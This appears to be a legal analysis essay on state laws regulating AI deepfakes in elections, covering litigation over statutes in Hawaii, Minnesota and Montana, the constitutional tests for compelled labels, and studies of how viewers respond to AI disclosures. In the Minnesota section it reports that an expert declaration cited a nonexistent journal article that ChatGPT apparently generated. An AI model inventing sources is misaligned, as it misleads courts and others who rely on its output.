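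A voter who thinks a candidate for governor will charge residents to use the beach might take a news photo of him, use AI to put a sign reading "PAY TO SWIM" in his hands, and post it with a call to vote against him. To be safe, she adds a label in the Act's own terms: "This image was manipulated by technical means and depicts conduct that did not occur." The label is more than seven times as long as the sign's text, so if the sign's lettering takes up a tenth of the picture, a label in letters of the same size takes up about three quarters. She must also fit in a reference to the original photo. The Act did not prescribe exact words, so she could try "Fake: never happened," but a judge might find that insufficient.

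California had a similar rule about letter size. In its October 2024 injunction, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the required label could fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote in his 2025 judgment that a mandatory disclaimer on parody would "kill the joke," a line that Park quoted. Deadpan humor depends on the viewer half believing what they see before realizing it is absurd, and a label of any size prevents that. Park therefore treated the safe harbor as compelled speech that changed the plaintiffs' message. For example, O'Brien's picture of Green demanding labels on satire would have needed a label.

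Hawaii can also reply with its argument about reasonable viewers. The law does not cover an obvious joke, so that joke needs no label, and a joke that viewers recognize only because of its label would deceive them without one. This is a reasonable account of what the state wants, but satirists must still predict which jokes a court will find obvious, and they face a criminal penalty if they guess wrong.

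The Harris video shows why states want the label in the video itself. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title of his YouTube post, which did not spoil the video for his audience. But the title was not part of the video, so it disappeared when Elon Musk shared the clip with a far larger audience. A label in the frame is more likely to survive reposting, but it also interferes more with the joke. The Bee challenged a similar disclosure law in New Mexico in August 2026 on the ground that a label "spoils the joke," according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*.

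Park's order permanently bars Hawaii's officials from enforcing Act 191 against anyone. It does not bind the candidates and voter organizations that could also sue under the Act, but their suits would face the same constitutional objections.

### Minnesota's statute

Minnesota's law is still in force, but no court has held that it is constitutional. The legislature passed it in 2023 and amended it in 2024. *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, Minnesota Statutes section 609.771, makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the consent of the person depicted and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The person spreading it must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again once absentee voting begins.

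The fake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it," and its production must have depended substantially on technology rather than on a human impersonator. The law therefore lets a comedian perform a script while imitating Harris unaided, but Kohls would risk violating it if he used a voice generator for the same script.

A first offense normally carries up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both. A repeat offense within five years can bring five years in prison. A convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or the office. Prosecutors, the person depicted and any candidate likely to be injured can ask a court to stop the distribution.

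Kohls sued in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared Musk's unlabeled post of the Harris video. They asked Judge Laura Provinzino for a preliminary injunction. Attorney General Keith Ellison defended the law with two expert declarations that free speech could not adequately counteract deepfakes. One, by Professor Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that did not exist. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the fake citation came from ChatGPT and that Provinzino excluded the whole declaration. She still denied the injunction the same day, January 10, 2025, but the state could no longer use Hancock's testimony on counterspeech, an issue on which California and Hawaii both lost.

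### Whether labeled parody is a deepfake

The Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026, holding that Kohls lacked standing. In an opinion quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), Chief Judge Steven Colloton reasoned that by labeling his videos as parody, Kohls told viewers not to take them as fact. The videos therefore "are not deep fakes under the statute," and he faced no threat of enforcement.

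The court held that labeled parody falls outside the law, but it did not extend that holding to unlabeled parody. Franson had standing because her repost carried no label and a reasonable person could have believed that Harris said those words. The same video was therefore lawful on Kohls's page but arguably criminal on Franson's. Provinzino may have gone further. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* by States United, which helped Ellison with the appeal, she held that the law does not apply to clearly unbelievable content such as parody or satire.

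Kohls also argued that the law would hurt his income by discouraging other people from sharing his work. The court found no evidence that anyone had held back because of Minnesota's law. Users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

In *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026) asked the full Eighth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had added a safe harbor that the legislature never wrote. On their reading, the statute's test is how realistic a recording is, and a title beside the recording does not change that. This reading is plausible, but so is the court's, because the test also depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and a reasonable person may read the title. If both readings are plausible, though, Kohls's speech was at least arguably illegal, which should have been enough for standing. The petition's main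 complaint was that the judges had instead asked whether the law actually covered his video.

Park used the "arguably" test in Hawaii and let the Bee's case proceed. The results differ partly because of the tests and partly because the Bee refused to label its work, while Kohls had already labeled his. But the Minnesota ruling protects Kohls less than it appears to. State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state statute, and the legislature could amend the law to cover labeled parody. Satirists who rely on the ruling must also keep using labels, which the Bee objected to in Hawaii.

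### Franson's delay and X's neutrality

Franson lost because she had waited sixteen months to sue. She had voted for the law in May 2023 and knew then what it prohibited. She argued that the 2024 amendments had changed the situation, but the court said they changed only the timing and penalties. She also argued that 2023 had no federal elections for her to post about. The court answered that there were state and local elections that year, and that she had not said she shared such videos only about federal candidates.

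Schulman and colleagues argued that delay should count only when it is too late to prevent the harm. They wrote that a law against criticizing the government would do as much harm in its tenth year as in its first. That is a good reason to let Franson's case continue, as the Eighth Circuit did, but a weaker reason to suspend a law before trial, because that remedy is meant for urgent cases. The plaintiffs had also agreed to pause the trial-court case during their appeal, and their lawyer said they wanted "guidance" on the constitutional question, which the judges declined to give. The judges left Provinzino free to consider a permanent injunction for Franson and new evidence of standing from Kohls.

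Musk's company X Corp. brought its own challenge to the Minnesota statute in 2025. Provinzino put X's constitutional claims on hold during the Kohls appeal but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the statute. On December 2, 2025, she ruled that X lacked standing to make that argument. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that she found no evidence that X ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to influence an election. X had said it leaves users to correct one another, and Provinzino concluded that it was "agnostic" about why they post fakes. X did not face this obstacle in California, where AB 2655 had required platforms to remove or label content regardless of the platforms' intent.

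The Eighth Circuit has since denied rehearing in the Kohls case, which is on hold for possible coordination with X's suit. X has amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Ellison has asked Provinzino to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that X still has not shown a credible threat of prosecution. If she agrees, the First Amendment question will depend on Franson, the only plaintiff whose standing the courts have accepted.

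## Montana's labelling rule and the case for disclosure

Satirists dislike labels, but many people who want to regulate election deepfakes see them as the gentler option. A labeled fake stays online, and viewers learn that AI made it before they decide what to think. Viewers also see the label at the same time as the fake, while a rebuttal or court ruling may come after the vote. A court may see a label as one of the milder alternatives that California failed to rule out.

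The people most determined to deceive voters will not label their work unless the law makes them. Montana, like Hawaii, requires labels by banning unlabeled fakes. A judge can therefore read the statute as a ban with an exception for labeled fakes or as a disclosure rule with a penalty, and that reading affects which constitutional test the state has to pass.

### What Public Citizen and the Brennan Center propose

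Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote a model state law whose structure Montana later used. It would prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates shortly before an election unless they carried a notice that AI had generated or manipulated them. It would exempt satire and parody.

In 2023 Public Citizen also petitioned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign-finance law. A federal statute already forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Public Citizen argued that a candidate who fabricates an opponent's statements does this, and it asked for a rule saying so, with exceptions for parody and prominently labeled fakes. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a rule but stated that the statute applies to fraud by any technology, including AI. This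 part of the statute still wouldn't cover an independent group that faked a candidate's confession, because it binds only candidates and people working for them.

Daniel Weiner and Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued in 2023 that labels should be the usual rule for deceptive synthetic media in campaigns. They would ban only the most harmful fakes, such as those meant to stop people from voting, and would exempt satire, parody and news coverage. This approach fits the case law fairly well, since judges are most willing to accept laws against lies about voting procedure. The drawback is that a fake confession to bribery would stay legal as long as it carried a label.

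### Two lines of precedent

Supporters of labels rely on *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The decision is best known for allowing corporations to spend money on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld a rule requiring certain television ads to name the group responsible, both in a spoken statement and on screen for at least four seconds. The Court applied the milder, campaign-finance form of exacting scrutiny, which requires a "substantial relation" between the disclosure and a "sufficiently important" government interest. The justices reasoned that disclosure doesn't prevent anyone from speaking. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court added that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive means.

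Opponents start from *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court struck down the rule, even though the information was true and useful. It treated the rule as content-based because making people say something they would have left out changes the content of their speech. In a footnote, the Court left room for a state to make fundraisers disclose that they are paid professionals.

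*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned notices that California required from pregnancy centers, most of them opposed to abortion. Licensed centers had to tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion, and unlicensed centers had to say they were unlicensed. Lawyers often cite the case to argue that compelled statements should receive strict scrutiny, but the Court found that the first notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. The second failed a still milder test of whether a disclosure is unjustified or unduly burdensome. For the second notice, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

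The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in Montana, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports were compelled non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

A law that requires speakers to identify themselves can be unconstitutional. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers," and the state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), partly because Ohio could fight fraud directly through its ban on false campaign statements. The Sixth Circuit struck down a later version of that ban in 2016, so a state defending a labelling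 rule can now argue that the more direct option is no longer available.

### Whether an AI label resembles a "paid for by" notice

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, argued in 2026 that his state's label is like the disclosures in *Citizens United*. There is a good case for the comparison. The Court approved those disclosures because they help voters give proper weight to different speakers and messages. A voter who takes a fabricated recording as evidence gives it the wrong weight, much like a voter who thinks neighbors paid for an ad that an oil company funded. Sponsors usually know whether they used AI as surely as they know who paid. Officials can also enforce the label without deciding whether the ad's political argument is right.

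Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, answered for the challengers that naming a sponsor helps prevent corruption by letting voters "follow the money", while an AI label comments on the message itself. The corruption point is weak because the *Citizens United* majority found the interest in informing voters sufficient on its own. The point about the message is stronger. A "paid for by" notice goes on every ad of a certain type, so nobody has to study the picture to know whether the rule applies, whereas Montana's label is required only if the picture creates a false impression and the sponsor meant to injure or deceive.

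A state could get closer to the campaign-finance model by requiring a notice on every political ad that contains AI-generated material. But the notice would also appear on ads where AI only drew the background, so voters would learn little from it about which ads were deceptive.

In October 2024, Judge Mendez held that California's label would fail even under exacting scrutiny, having found that it could fill the screen, so he did not have to decide whether the comparison was sound. He spared the spoken label for audio-only recordings, which he called "not unduly burdensome," according to a Politico report excerpted by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represented Kohls. That exception suggested that a short label might survive where listeners have only a voice to judge by. The August 2025 judgment blocked AB 2839 for the named plaintiffs only, so a political consultant planning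 a cloned-voice robocall in California cannot rely on the ruling.

### What Montana required

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) reaches fewer speakers than Hawaii's law did. It covers people and organizations "working in an official election capacity" that pay for or sponsor an ad within 60 days of the start of voting. The Act does not define "official election capacity," but the phrase probably excludes a citizen who texts a meme to a friend, and perhaps a lone leafleteer like McIntyre.

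The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or synthetic media that depicts a candidate or party and is meant to "injure the reputation of the candidate or party or otherwise deceive a voter." It must also look to a reasonable person like something that really happened, or give a fundamentally different impression from the original. The sponsor is liable if they knew or should have known the item was a deepfake. This is a lower standard than in Hawaii, which required recklessness, or California, which required knowledge and malice.

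The Act lets a sponsor run a deepfake if it carries a prescribed label. In print, the label must be in bold type of at least 12 points. In a video, it must stay on screen throughout and take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height. In audio, it must last at least eight seconds. The Act exempts satire, parody, broadcasters paid to air a deepfake, and news programs that acknowledge the content may be AI-generated.

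These demands are modest for a mailer, since the label is 22 words long and, unlike Hawaii's, does not have to match the largest lettering on the page. They are harder to meet on radio, where the label's eight seconds take up about a quarter of a 30-second spot and more than half of a 15-second one. Monforton and Schulman (2026) pointed out in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the Ninth Circuit has rejected a health warning that took up 20 percent of an advertisement.

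The label's wording is a bigger problem than its size. The sponsor must state that AI has "significantly edited" the item and that the item shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful." If a mailer accurately reports that a senator voted to raise the gas tax but illustrates the vote with an invented scene, a reader could easily take the label to mean that the vote never happened. A plainer notice, such as "AI altered this image," would avoid most of that confusion.

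The penalties increase each time the Commissioner of Political Practices, the state's campaign regulator, finds enough basis for a complaint. The first finding can bring a civil penalty. The commissioner must refer the second for misdemeanor prosecution, with up to six months in jail, and the third for felony prosecution, with up to two years in prison. Candidates and parties can also sue for an injunction and legal fees. If they prove actual damages, they can recover those and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

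### The complaints against Dan Bartel

Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, is treasurer of a political committee called Accountability in State Government. During the 2026 primary season, the committee sent mailers attacking fellow Republicans. Two used real photographs of the candidates Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, altered to add pride flags and pronoun buttons, with text accusing them of funding a "woke agenda." A third showed Representative Llew Jones at a gas pump where fuel cost an "arm" and a "leg." None carried the label, and each drew a complaint to the commissioner. If the commissioner had upheld all three complaints, they would have been enough to reach the felony stage.

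Carlson defended the law with the usual case for disclosure. "The law doesn't even say they can't lie about me," she told Drew in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. It only required Bartel to disclose the alteration. Drew also checked the votes behind the mailers and found that the candidates had supported an annual bill of arts and culture grants, which passed the Montana House 95 to 5 in 2023 with Bartel's vote. Voters would have learned from a label that the flags were fake, but not that almost the whole House had voted for the bill. Drew's article is a good example of counterspeech because it supplied that information, but it probably did not reach everyone who got a mailer.

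Bartel and the committee sued on May 6, 2026. The complaints stayed open through the June primary and into August. The day before the preliminary injunction hearing, Commissioner Chris Gallus filed a declaration that the images fell "squarely" within definitions of satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The Institute, which represents Bartel, accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling.

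Gallus's reading of the exemption is sensible, since few voters would think that Jones had really posed beside a pump that listed its prices in limbs. The pride-flag photographs are less obviously a joke. In either case, an exemption that takes four months to apply does little for a speaker whose election is six weeks away. State senator Janet Ellis, the law's sponsor, told KTVQ that the law "just requires disclosure" (*Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). That description is incomplete, because Bartel had to either print a label he thought was false or leave it off and risk an official deciding that the images were not jokes.

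### Judge Watters's ruling

Judge Susan Watters granted the preliminary injunction on September 16, 2026. AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits over state AI laws, summarizes the order in *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Watters held that the plaintiffs had standing and that the promised dismissals did not make the case moot. Bartel was planning more AI-generated ads for the general election, and Gallus's declaration concerned only the three old mailers. Watters found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint, so she applied strict scrutiny rather than the milder test for campaign disclosure. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

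The viewpoint finding depends on the law's focus on negative ads. Monforton and Schulman argued that a sponsor may circulate a flattering fake of Donald Trump playing professional football but not an insulting one of him in a fascist's uniform. The law is less one-sided than their example suggests, because the words "or otherwise deceive a voter" also cover a flattering fake meant to fool people. But intent to injure a candidate's reputation is enough by itself, while a flattering fake is covered only if its maker intends to deceive. According to the challengers' reply brief, Knudsen did not dispute that the law discriminated by viewpoint, so Watters had little reason to examine how far that wording corrects the imbalance.

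Another state could remove that defect by requiring labels on both flattering and insulting fakes. The choice of legal test for labels would then matter much more. Courts in the Ninth Circuit would probably still apply strict scrutiny after *X Corp.*, but the state could argue that a short, neutral notice on paid ads is closer to the disclaimers upheld in *Citizens United*.

There was little evidence that Montana needed the rule. Ellis had told legislators in 2025 that she had not heard of deepfakes being used in the state. Montana pointed to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, and Monforton and Schulman replied that prosecutors there had charged the consultant under an ordinary voter-suppression law, much like one Montana already has. But a jury acquitted him in June 2025, which makes it harder to present such laws as a reliable substitute for a labelling rule. The acquittal does not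 prove that they are useless, since he argued in part that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it.

Watters limited the injunction to Bartel and his committee, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for everyone when an order protecting the plaintiffs would give them full relief. The challengers had quoted a recent Ninth Circuit ruling that a content-based law which fails strict scrutiny "cannot be enforced against anyone," but that statement concerns a law's validity, while *CASA* limits what a judge can order. Bartel could therefore send unlabeled AI mailers before the November election, but a rival committee that did the same still risked a complaint.

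The state had 30 days to appeal the injunction and does not appear to have done so. The case continues before Watters, who has not yet made a final ruling on the law.

### Labels in practice

By October 11, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. *Fortune* reported that month that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose the use of AI. The undisclosed videos may have been legal, since many states require no label and some of the videos only used AI in place of stock footage. Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose AI use. In a 2024 experiment, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University found that viewers thought less of a candidate whose own ad carried an AI label.

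A label can also fail to tell viewers which parts of a video are real. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted an AI-generated video of Senator Chuck Schumer, with a small label saying so. Schumer had said the words to a news outlet, but not on camera. A viewer who noticed the label might reasonably have concluded that the quotation was fake too.

Research on news headlines suggests that this mistake is common. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. Labeling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. These results give some support to Bartel's complaint that a label would cast doubt on accurate claims about voting records, although a headline is not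 a campaign mailer.

Other studies suggest that labels may do too little. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2025 on 1,601 Americans who read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that AI had written the text, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. Their response may be rational, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A faked recording is different because its force depends on the event having happened.

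Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested that case more directly in a 2026 study. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first saw a warning that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. If voters react the same way to a candidate's fake confession, a state will find it harder to show that its label does enough good to justify compelling speech. But the same result would help a state defend a ban, because it suggests that a label is not an adequate substitute.
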